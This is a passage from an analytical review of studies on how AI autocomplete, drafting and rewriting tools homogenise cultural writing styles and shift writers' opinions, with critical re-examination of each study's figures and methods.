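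The biryani essays differ in a similar way. A person writing alone makes chicken biryani in the style of Malabar, a region on India's south-west coast, with nutmeg, and serves it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. This writer adds that the Mughals are supposed to have brought the dish to India. A writer using autocomplete likes biryani for its "rich flavors and spices", uses "aromatic basmati rice", and asks readers which type of biryani is their favourite. The researchers call words such as "rich" and "aromatic" exoticising because they present an everyday dish as a foreign treat. Menus in India also use these words, so whether the criticism is fair depends on how often they appear and what they replace.

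Further examples in the paper's appendix are more mixed:

- **Onam**, a harvest festival in Kerala. The unassisted writer explains that the feast includes meat or fish in the north of the state but is mainly vegetarian elsewhere. The assisted writer names the feast but doesn't describe it, and otherwise mentions flowers, traditional clothes and a get-together.
- **Pongal**, a harvest festival in south India. Here the assisted essay is arguably the more informative one. It says that the festival honours the sun god and mentions kolams, patterns that people draw on the ground. The unassisted essay describes a bonfire with neighbours and a visit to the temple, but doesn't explain what the festival is for.

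The assisted biryani essay names a regional variety, from Hyderabad, although the researchers write that the assisted essays lacked such details. Each pair of essays also comes from two people, who may differ in region, cooking or patience with a paid task. The examples make flattening easy to recognise but don't show how common it was. A natural next step would be to count the named dishes, rituals and places in each of the 472 essays, as Bhagat and colleagues did for model-written stories.

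### Favourites hardly changed

If suggestions had replaced people's preferences, assisted Indians should have named more Western favourites. The evidence for this is thin:

| Choice among Indian writers | Without suggestions (24 people) | With suggestions (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 3 (8.3%) |
| Christmas | 3 (12.5%) | 5 (13.9%) |
| An Indian public figure | 13 (54%) | 23 (64%) |

The last figure differs from the one in the text of the paper, which reports a fall to 16 of 36, or 44 per cent. The appendix lists 16 different Indians and the number of people who chose each. Five people chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president APJ Abdul Kalam, so 23 of the 36 wrote about an Indian. The share therefore rose from 54 to 64 per cent. With so few writers, that rise may well be due to chance, but there is no evidence of a fall.

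The share of Indians naming Christmas barely changed either. Five of the 36 in the assisted group named it, and the unassisted group's rate would have given four or five. Sushi looks more suggestive, since the model kept proposing it and all three Indians who named it were in the assisted group. But if three of the 60 Indians would have named sushi anyway, chance alone would have put all three in that group about 21 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues say that the sample is too small for strong conclusions here, and that participants often passed over the first suggestion in favour of what they really liked.

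### How a default steers a writer

The first suggestions were certainly Western. For food, the model always began with pizza or sushi, and for festivals with Christmas. For public figures, all but one of the first names it offered Indians were Western, and none was the person the writer finally chose. (Tastes in celebrities vary so much that the first guess may seldom have been right for Americans either, but the researchers analysed only the Indian essays.)

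The researchers' instructions to the model didn't ask for Western suggestions or mention any country. In an earlier trial, they added "Give American suggestions" and the model behaved the same way, offering Western suggestions at first and Indian ones once the text contained something Indian. When a person has typed only "My favorite food is", the model has nothing but English text to work from, so it suggests the most likely continuation in its training data. An American who wants to write about pizza can press Tab to accept the suggestion, while someone who wants to write about dosa has to type the first letters, or the whole word, before the suggestions become useful.

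In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe how such a suggestion affects the writer. They interviewed 19 people in the United States and Britain who had just written about social media with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side, a kind of tool that can also shift opinions. Each participant watched a replay of the writing session and explained what they had been thinking. Many had still been forming a sentence when the grey text appeared. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Judging a finished phrase took less effort than composing one, and people tended to keep a phrase they broadly agreed with, even when they wouldn't have written it themselves. One participant called suggestions "more like a default". Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete the text later.

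The same people refused suggestions that contradicted their own experience, which may explain why the Indian writers' favourites hardly changed while their descriptions seem to have become blander. Someone whose favourite festival is Diwali knows that "Christmas" is wrong and types over it. "Because of the lights and sweets" is harder to refuse because it is true, but it replaces what the writer might have said about the goddess, and the next suggestion builds on it. By then the model has adapted to India only in that it suggests what many texts about Diwali have in common.

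This account fits both experiments, but neither tested it. Bhat and colleagues studied opinions and used an older model whose suggestions typically appeared only after the writer had stopped typing for about two seconds. To test the account directly, researchers could ask writers to note what they plan to say about a festival before the suggestions start, then check which of those points appear in the finished text.

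### Newer models

Agarwal's team ran the experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's latest model and is now several generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat with a newer model. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and their experiment can't show how people would have written without suggestions because every participant received them.

Studies of newer models suggest that many still lean toward the United States when they know nothing about the user. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the values of eight models with those of six countries. Five models, including GPT-5, came closest to the United States. The older GPT-4 matched every country tested except the United States, so newer models are not necessarily less American. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5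 Flash for advice on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice for Indians was 0.82 points more individualist than Indians' own survey answers. Questions about authority at work showed the opposite pattern, so a newer model would not necessarily make an Indian's email to the boss less deferential.

Other defaults are less consistent. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* asked models to guess a user's country without any clues. They most often answered that it was unknown, and the country they named most often was the United States. Yet the same models preferred metric units, which Americans seldom use. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compares the metaphors that models produce with and without a named culture. When no culture was named, metaphors for time and death were closer to the American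 ones than to some others, but metaphors for success were sometimes closer to those of another country.

All of these studies asked models for complete answers. Autocomplete has less context at the start of a text and gains more with every word the writer adds, so a newer model might still suggest pizza first but need fewer typed letters before it suggests dosa.

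## Emails and essays drafted or rewritten by a model

Autocomplete suggests a few words at a time, but Gmail and Outlook can now also draft a whole email or rewrite one the user has typed. A complete draft sets the email's tone as well as its content, such as how soon it gets to the point and how many apologies it contains. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that tone does not match the writer's culture.

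### Writing to the boss in Japan and the United States

The experiment uses the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context communication, where the reader infers much of the message from the situation and the relationship, and low-context communication, where the writer puts it into words. Researchers usually describe Japan as high-context and the United States as low-context. A Japanese employee who thinks the boss is wrong might write to "consult" him about a concern, while an American might say that she disagrees. Sakai and colleagues also count apologies, thanks and polite phrasing as high-context.

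The participants, 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees, each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. One email asked for leave at short notice for a friend's wedding, one objected to a change of plan, and one turned down extra work. Participants wrote their first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a ready-made draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The direct request for leave includes the statement that missing the wedding "is truly not an option for me", while the indirect one includes "I apologize for this selfish request".

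A bilingual coder then counted 20 kinds of high-context marker, such as hedges ("might"), polite requests ("would it be possible to") and apologies. The score is the number of markers per 100 words, using English translations of the Japanese emails. The Japanese participants' unaided emails scored clearly higher than the Americans'. The drafts changed the scores as follows:

| Writers | Draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of final email from the draft |
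|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 87% |
| Japanese | Indirect | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Direct | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | Indirect | +4.90 | 94% |

Drafts can therefore move people away from their usual style in either direction, and the effect isn't limited to Western models and non-Western users. One American kept the draft's "Thank you for your hard work", a stock opening in Japanese business emails.

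The shifts were largest when a draft clashed with the writer's norms, but this doesn't mean that people are more easily influenced by an unfamiliar style. It would happen to anyone who keeps nearly all of every draft. Suppose a share k of the final email comes from a draft with score D, and the writer adds the rest in a personal style with score B. The email then scores about kD + (1 − k)B, so the change from an unaided email is

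kD + (1 − k)B − B = k(D − B)

This is zero when the draft matches the writer's own style and grows with the distance between them. Suppose Japanese writers score 10 unaided and Americans score 5, one draft scores 10 and the other 5, and everyone keeps 90 per cent of the draft they are given. Each mismatched draft then moves the writer's score by 4.5, and each matching draft doesn't change it. The real results look much like this. The Japanese participants resisted the direct draft a little, keeping less of it than of the indirect one, while the Americans kept about the same share of both.

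Differences between people from the same country almost disappeared too. In the study's statistical model, a person whose unaided email had one more marker per 100 words than a compatriot's had only about 0.07 more in the assisted emails. Some of this narrowing would happen without AI, because each email dealt with a different situation, and someone who apologises a lot when asking for leave may not when objecting to a plan. A second unaided email from each person would have shown how much of the narrowing was due to the change of situation.

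Another weakness is that the unaided email always came first, so participants may have been more tired or more practised by the time they saw a draft. Fatigue or practice could account for part of the change in any row of the table, but neither can explain why the two drafts had opposite effects, because the researchers varied which draft came first.

The drafts also differed more than everyday drafts would. Three models wrote 54 of them, and for each type of email the researchers chose the scenario with the widest gap between the most and least indirect draft. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. The results also leave out people who did not want both drafts, who were three of the 89 Japanese participants and 50 of the 139 Americans. One of these Americans said that writing from real feelings "feels more genuine".

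All three direct drafts came from English prompts and all three indirect ones from Japanese prompts. Across the 54 drafts, Japanese prompts had an average score of 10.48 and English prompts 7.75. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese will therefore usually get one that is less direct than the experiment's direct drafts. The choice of model matters about as much as the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 8.65 in English, higher than GPT-5.5's 8.08 in Japanese.

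The score mostly measures courtesy. Apologies, polite requests and words such as "sincerely" accounted for most of the original difference between the countries. "I hope this email finds you well" also counts as a high-context marker, although it is a standard phrase in American emails. Counting phrases can't detect what a writer deliberately leaves unsaid, which was central to Hall's idea. The study did not survey Japanese managers on whether they would find the more direct emails rude.

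### Which regional expressions disappear

People who write their own text before asking a model to polish it have already chosen its content and tone, so one might expect more of both to survive. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* tested this with emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Five small open models rewrote them, and a program checked for 108 regional expressions. When the instruction was to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed about half of the expressions:

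| Type of expression | Example | Typical replacement | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" | "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" | "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" | "Take necessary action" | 37.1% |
| All | | | 53.1% |

The paper's headline figure is much lower, at 10.26 per cent. It is an average over 1,490 texts, which contained only 624 regional expressions, 539 of them American. The paper says it excluded texts with no such expressions, but its sample sizes suggest that it counted them as having lost nothing. The 53.1 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what happens to an expression like "kindly" when someone uses it.

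Users ask for some of these changes. A person who wants correct grammar may be glad to lose "discuss about". But "Respected sir" is not a mistake, and replacing it with "Hello" makes the text less respectful. Expressions like this were the most likely to disappear, perhaps because a text keeps its factual meaning without them.

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the losses by 29 per cent compared with asking for a more professional text. A neutral request to improve clarity and grammar reduced them by 19 per cent, so about two-thirds of the benefit came from dropping the request for professionalism. When given the preservation instruction, the models also sometimes kept a word but lost its social meaning. For example, "kindly" remained but no longer conveyed deference to a superior. In one model, such cases rose from 8 to 23 per cent. Speakers of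 the three varieties did not judge the results, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found a similar limit when models from three companies rewrote personal stories. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third but did not alter their direction. The models used longer words and fewer first-person pronouns. Transcripts of spoken memories changed the most, and already formal written recollections changed less. As with the email drafts, the direction of the change depended on the original style. Contractions such as "don't" became rarer in the transcripts but slightly more common in the formal recollections, so the models seem to have moved both toward a middle style.

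The common style may be American. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether software could identify writers' language backgrounds from scientific abstracts. After GPT-4o rewrote abstracts from the oldest period in the study, the software correctly identified as few as 11.3 per cent of the British ones, but more of the American ones than before. The paper suggests that the software was mistaking other writers for Americans. That is plausible, but these two results don't show how the software labelled the British abstracts.

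### Edits that change the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for larger changes than replacing "kindly" with "please", which leaves a writer's argument intact. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

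The models changed the essays far more than the students did. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by at least 40 per cent. The students typically changed the frequency of each type of word by less than 5 per cent.

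Some edits changed an essay's claims. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It left in the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new reason contradicted.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that models often changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples and the map, not a count. Embeddings also respond to style, so an essay can move far on the map without making a new argument. Some of the experts' comments concerned content, which conflicted with the instruction to correct only grammar. This conflict probably isn't the main cause of the changes, because the models changed the essays even more when they did not receive the comments.

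The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used it for less than 40 per cent of their text or not at all, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who had written alone.

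The comparison between heavy users and people without access is not randomised, because participants chose how much to use the model. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not. The revised student essays are stronger evidence, because the models and the students started from identical drafts.

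### A narrower range of styles

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* that rewriting by a model preserves a text's core meaning but makes styles more uniform. In the study's most direct test of this, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Across all the kinds of text the models rewrote, 87 per cent of the similarity scores between original and rewritten versions were above 0.95.

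This is consistent with the examples from the student essays. Two opposite statements can have a high cosine similarity, and a long text with one sentence reversed could easily score above 0.95. The scores show that the rewritten texts kept their subject and most of their content, but they can't show that the texts kept every claim.

Sourati and colleagues measured variety in style by scoring the complexity of each text's writing and calculating the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21 to 50 per cent. Because variance uses squared distances, the typical distance from the mean shrank less, by about 11 to 29 per cent.

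The result also depends on the model and the instruction. The paper's main comparison covers three models, two instructions and two kinds of text, or 12 combinations. Variance fell in 11 of them, by a statistically significant amount in ten. In the twelfth, Llama 3's grammar corrections raised the variance of the abstracts by 23 per cent. All three models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

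Most of the study's more than 880,000 texts come from a separate analysis of Reddit stories, local American news and computer science abstracts published between 2018 and 2024. The variance of writing complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. The estimated share of AI-written text reliably predicted later changes in variance in the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not in the news articles. Changes in who writes and what they write about could also affect these trends, so the rewriting test gives better evidence of what the models themselves do.

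Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hides an author's personal traits. They trained programs to guess traits such as age, gender, personality and political party from people's original writing, then applied them to rewritten versions. The programs' scores fell by about six points out of 100 on average, but usually remained well above chance. The exception was age, for which the score fell from 35.1 to 26.0, close to the 24.4 expected from guessing. The programs were also more likely to label authors as older, male and Democratic when given the rewritten versions.

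The programs had learned only from original texts and could miss a clue that survived in a different form, so the decline does not prove that the clues had disappeared. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in their autocomplete experiment by training and testing a separate classifier on assisted essays. Sourati and colleagues did not test for culture or nationality, so their results bear on cultural flattening only indirectly.

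### What drafting and rewriting each remove

When a model drafts an email or essay, it makes many of the choices that would otherwise have revealed the writer's habits, such as whether to apologise or take a side. When it rewrites a text, the writer has already made those choices, but the model can undo them one at a time, for example by changing "Respected sir" to "Hello". The writer can then compare the two versions, whereas people who start from a model's draft may never find out how they would have put it themselves.

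In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared how drafting and rewriting by a model affect readers. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant could edit the result. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs and their authors without knowing which paragraphs involved AI.

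| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
| List of reasons | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

Having the model rewrite a finished paragraph had about half the effect of having it draft one. Giving the model the writer's reasons hardly helped, which suggests that readers were reacting to the wording and tone at least as much as to the arguments. Even with their own version for comparison, writers changed the model's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly.

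Readers in the British study thought the assisted writers held more extreme opinions, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users' essays were more neutral. This may be because the model in the British study always received some indication of the writer's position, while a person writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without giving an opinion.

### Who gains from standard English

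Many people want these changes. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers preferred the assisted paragraph to their own 63 per cent of the time, in about half of those cases because it expressed their opinion better. Readers rated assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers found AI-written abstracts slightly more readable than human ones (73.0 against 67.9).

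Readers also judged the writers more favourably. Assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that a reader would take the writer for a native English speaker, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 80 per cent. Readers thought the writers were more educated and had higher incomes, too. Weaker writers gained the most in some respects. Assistance raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident.

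These figures make it hard to treat every loss of personal or regional style as harm. A job applicant may reasonably prefer standard phrases to a distinctive sentence that makes an employer doubt her English. But part of the advantage of standard phrases comes from readers' prejudice against other ways of writing. The tool helps writers avoid this prejudice but does not reduce it. The British writers welcomed greater clarity but generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their background or political views.

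Demand is clearest among people who have to work in a second language. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review, comparing authors' output before and after signs of AI use first appeared in their abstracts. Output rose by 43 to 89 per cent, depending on the website, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24 to 46 per cent among authors with European-sounding names in English-speaking countries.

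These differences fit the idea that AI helps most where writing English takes the most effort. However, names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and the study can't establish that AI caused the increases. A scientist entering a productive period writes more papers, so has more chances to show a first sign of AI use.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, examined the style of 5.65 million papers with authors in non-English-speaking countries. They treated a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a word, such as "delve", whose use had at least quadrupled in its field. By 2024, these papers had moved closer to the style of American papers than the rest had. The change was tiny, at 0.4 per cent of the similarity score, or roughly a tenth of the usual variation between papers. It was largest for teams from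 a single country whose language is distant from English. The study does not establish whether the change reflects fairer access to journals or greater dependence on one standard.

Scientific papers are also well suited to standard English, because their readers mainly want to know what the researchers did and found. In an email to a boss, the wording is part of the relationship. Even in science, polished writing is a less useful sign of quality once anyone can produce it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

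Readers may also respond differently when they know a model helped. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) showed people messages of apology or blame, some with a label saying the sender had used AI. Readers took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The situations were imagined, but the result matters for the apologetic email drafts because an apology loses much of its value if the reader doubts that the sender chose it.

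A model can also help people write in a second language without writing for them. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Ki, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 234 speakers of Spanish, German or Chinese learned English slang from social media posts and used it in messages to an imagined friend. Native speakers' ratings of the messages improved most when the learners had read an AI explanation of what each expression meant and how to use it. Definitions and simplified versions of the posts helped less. But the learners generally thought more highly of their messages than the native speakers did, and their writing still fell well short of what native speakers produced with the same words.

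## How biased suggestions change writers' opinions

People can use a model's phrases without adopting its opinions, so researchers studying whether suggestions change minds have to ask writers for their views separately, after they finish writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Two of the three groups had autocomplete from GPT-3, with hidden instructions to favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with favourable suggestions said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Critical suggestions moved opinions the other way by a similar amount. Jakesch and colleagues call this effect latent persuasion, because a model can change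 its users' minds by making some views easier to express than others, even if nobody intended it to.

Participants reported their earlier opinions only from memory, at the end of the experiment, and the suggestions seem to have altered these memories too.

### Two experiments with 2,582 people

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The paper reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers committed themselves to a plan before collecting data. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both designs:

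| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Essay topic | Standardised testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Slant of the suggestions | In favour of testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| Opinions recorded | After writing | Weeks before writing, and after |
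| Comparisons | Writing alone; reading a list of the model's arguments first | Writing alone; a warning before writing; a debriefing afterwards |

The autocomplete worked much like the one in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but the suggestions in the first experiment were about 24 words, long enough for a complete argument. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in Science News, gives an example from the death penalty essays. After a participant typed "In my view," the model suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

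Participants later rated their position on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". The survey also asked about unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. In the first experiment, people who had used the autocomplete were, on average, almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who had written alone. A shift of this size could mean that half of them moved one point, or that one in eight moved from "no" to "yes".

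In the second experiment, the opinions of people who wrote with the model's suggestions moved toward its position, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so a chance difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the essays also moved toward the model's position.

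Few participants noticed the slant. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those with autocomplete called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most denied that the suggestions had influenced them. But the phrase combines two judgements, and someone may call a one-sided argument balanced because it is reasonable. People who already agree with a suggestion also have less reason to object. In the 2023 experiment, 10 per cent of people noticed an imbalance when the model's suggestions matched their opinion, compared with 30 per cent when the suggestions contradicted it.

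### People who accepted none of the text

About 30 per cent of the people offered suggestions in the first experiment never accepted one, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. These people chose to refuse the text, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text, so the group that accepted nothing probably included more than its share of people opposed to testing. That should have put the group's answers further from the model's, but they still ended up closer. Dolan gives no separate figure for this group, so its shift may have been smaller than the average.

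A suggestion can influence an essay even if the writer doesn't use its text. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied a person's odds of writing about it in their own words by 1.65. If 10 per cent of people would have raised a topic anyway, about 15.5 per cent would raise it after seeing such a suggestion.

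Some of this link may run in the other direction, because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun. A person already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal, but the interviews make some influence plausible. One participant said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Another disliked the model's praise of social media and argued against it, so the suggestions still determined the subject.

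If these findings hold, the model may have influenced what a person wrote or thought even if their AI reliance score is 0.

### Live suggestions compared with a list

To test whether reading the model's arguments was enough to cause the shift, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group in the first experiment those arguments as a fixed list before they wrote, with no autocomplete. The list changed opinions less than the live suggestions did. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, easier access to biased information does not fully explain the influence.

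The result fits the idea that people come to believe what they help write. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team expected a shift because older psychological research had found that changing what people write can change what they think.

But the list and the autocomplete also differ in other ways. People read the list before starting the essay, whereas suggestions kept appearing while they wrote, closer in time to the survey. The suggestions also fitted the sentence in progress and were harder to skip. Any of these differences could make an argument more persuasive, even if writing played no part. Keeping the list beside the essay would remove the difference in timing. Showing people live suggestions they couldn't accept would help measure how much being able to accept them adds.

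### Rival explanations

Williams-Ceci says that the experiments can't identify which psychological mechanism changes writers' opinions, and names three candidates. Under cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their opinion conflicts with what they have just written, so they adjust the opinion they report. Under self-perception, they infer from what they wrote that they must believe it. Under biased scanning, the writing task brings to mind arguments for one side, which people still remember when the survey begins.

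These explanations lead to different predictions. Dissonance should shift opinions most among people who wrote against their earlier opinion, and self-perception among people who had no firm opinion. Biased scanning should affect even people who only read the suggestions, and its effect should fade as they forget the arguments. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions is easiest to explain by biased scanning, but the other explanations remain possible because the suggestions may have changed what these people typed themselves.

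Jakesch and colleagues considered two further explanations for their results. The first is that the model may have given writers new information. They argue that its influence should then have grown as the arguments accumulated, but it was about the same from the first sentence to the last. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since one good argument at the start could produce the same pattern. The second is that people may have deferred to the model as an expert. Among participants who shared its opinion, 84 per cent considered it knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable. Yet participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to agree with it.

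Participants might also have guessed the purpose of the experiment and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But when Jakesch and colleagues asked them about the purpose, only about 14 per cent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most participants in the later experiments also denied having been influenced, which seems an unlikely answer from someone trying to please the researchers.

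### Warnings and debriefings

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the model's bias before they wrote and debriefed others right after. Neither measure reduced the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased".

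News reports give different impressions of how specific the warning was. Science News compares it to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, while Scientific American describes it as a warning about possible misinformation. The wording matters because a notice about mistakes gives people no reason to distrust an argument that is one-sided but has no mistakes in it.

The researchers had expected the messages to help, because similar ones have protected people against misinformation. A likely reason for the difference is that misinformation contains a false claim, which a forewarned reader can look for and reject. The suggestion about cruel and unusual punishment is an argument that a reader may find convincing even after learning that the model is biased. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical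 suggestions instead. "No matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong," the participant said.

If people come to believe what they have written, a debriefing has the further disadvantage of coming after the essay is written. Writers who are told that the model was biased still don't learn which ideas in their essay came from it.

The experiment was probably too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose that the 1,097 participants were divided evenly into four groups: no autocomplete, autocomplete alone, autocomplete with a warning, and autocomplete with a debriefing. Each group would have about 274 people. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be

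1.2 × √(2/274) ≈ 0.10

Taking the earlier opinions into account would lower this somewhat. Even so, if a warning cut a half-point shift by a fifth, or 0.1 points, the reduction could easily go undetected. The result is much better evidence that a warning doesn't remove most of the effect.

Röttger and colleagues also found that warnings made little difference, but they measured writers' choices rather than their opinions. They showed 669 British writers a pop-up message before they edited a model's paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own. Some messages were specific, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Without a message, writers edited 23.1 per cent of the paragraphs and preferred the model's version 57.8 per cent of the time. None of the messages changed either figure by a statistically significant amount.

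In Gao and colleagues' experiment, an overview of the model's values reduced people's reliance on its suggestions, but accepting less of the suggested text may not protect writers' opinions if the opinions of people who accept none of it also shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion to work. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking a model for help, so that he knows the original idea was his.

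### How long the effect lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts until the next day. Repeated use could also strengthen the shift, since many people see autocomplete suggestions every time they write an email.

Research on chatbots used to persuade people offers a rough comparison. The 2026 study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, about 15 per cent of its original size. If autocomplete's effect faded at the same rate, a shift of half a point would shrink to about 0.07 points. But people who have debated an issue may remember it differently from people who have only seen suggestions about it.

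Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found no such decline over two weeks. Their 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards, and was 6.81 about two weeks later among the 47 people who returned.

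The study's design makes this result harder to trust. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people repeat them, and because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, this drift could be mistaken for persuasion. The scenarios without persuasion included both high and low ratings, so the same drift could cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Even if they are right, the study tested deliberate persuasion in conversation and provides little evidence about how long the effects of autocomplete last.

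### Ordinary models and cultural beliefs

Williams-Ceci and colleagues instructed their models to favour one side of a political issue. Their experiments show that suggestions can change opinions, but they do not show that an ordinary model changes what people believe about a culture.

Ordinary autocomplete may promote a view less consistently than the autocomplete in these political experiments. When Jakesch and colleagues first instructed GPT-3 to support one side, its suggestions switched to the other side if the writer argued strongly for it. To prevent this, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Agarwal and colleagues' autocomplete also adapted to what people had written. A cultural slant that remains after the model has adapted might still influence people, but the political experiments can't show by how much.

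An ordinary model can nevertheless change the opinions in a text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared people's posts on feminism with versions produced by Google's Gemma 3. The comparison excluded versions that switched sides, but the rest were still systematically more favourable to feminism than the originals. The shift was in the text, and the people who wrote the posts may not have changed their minds.

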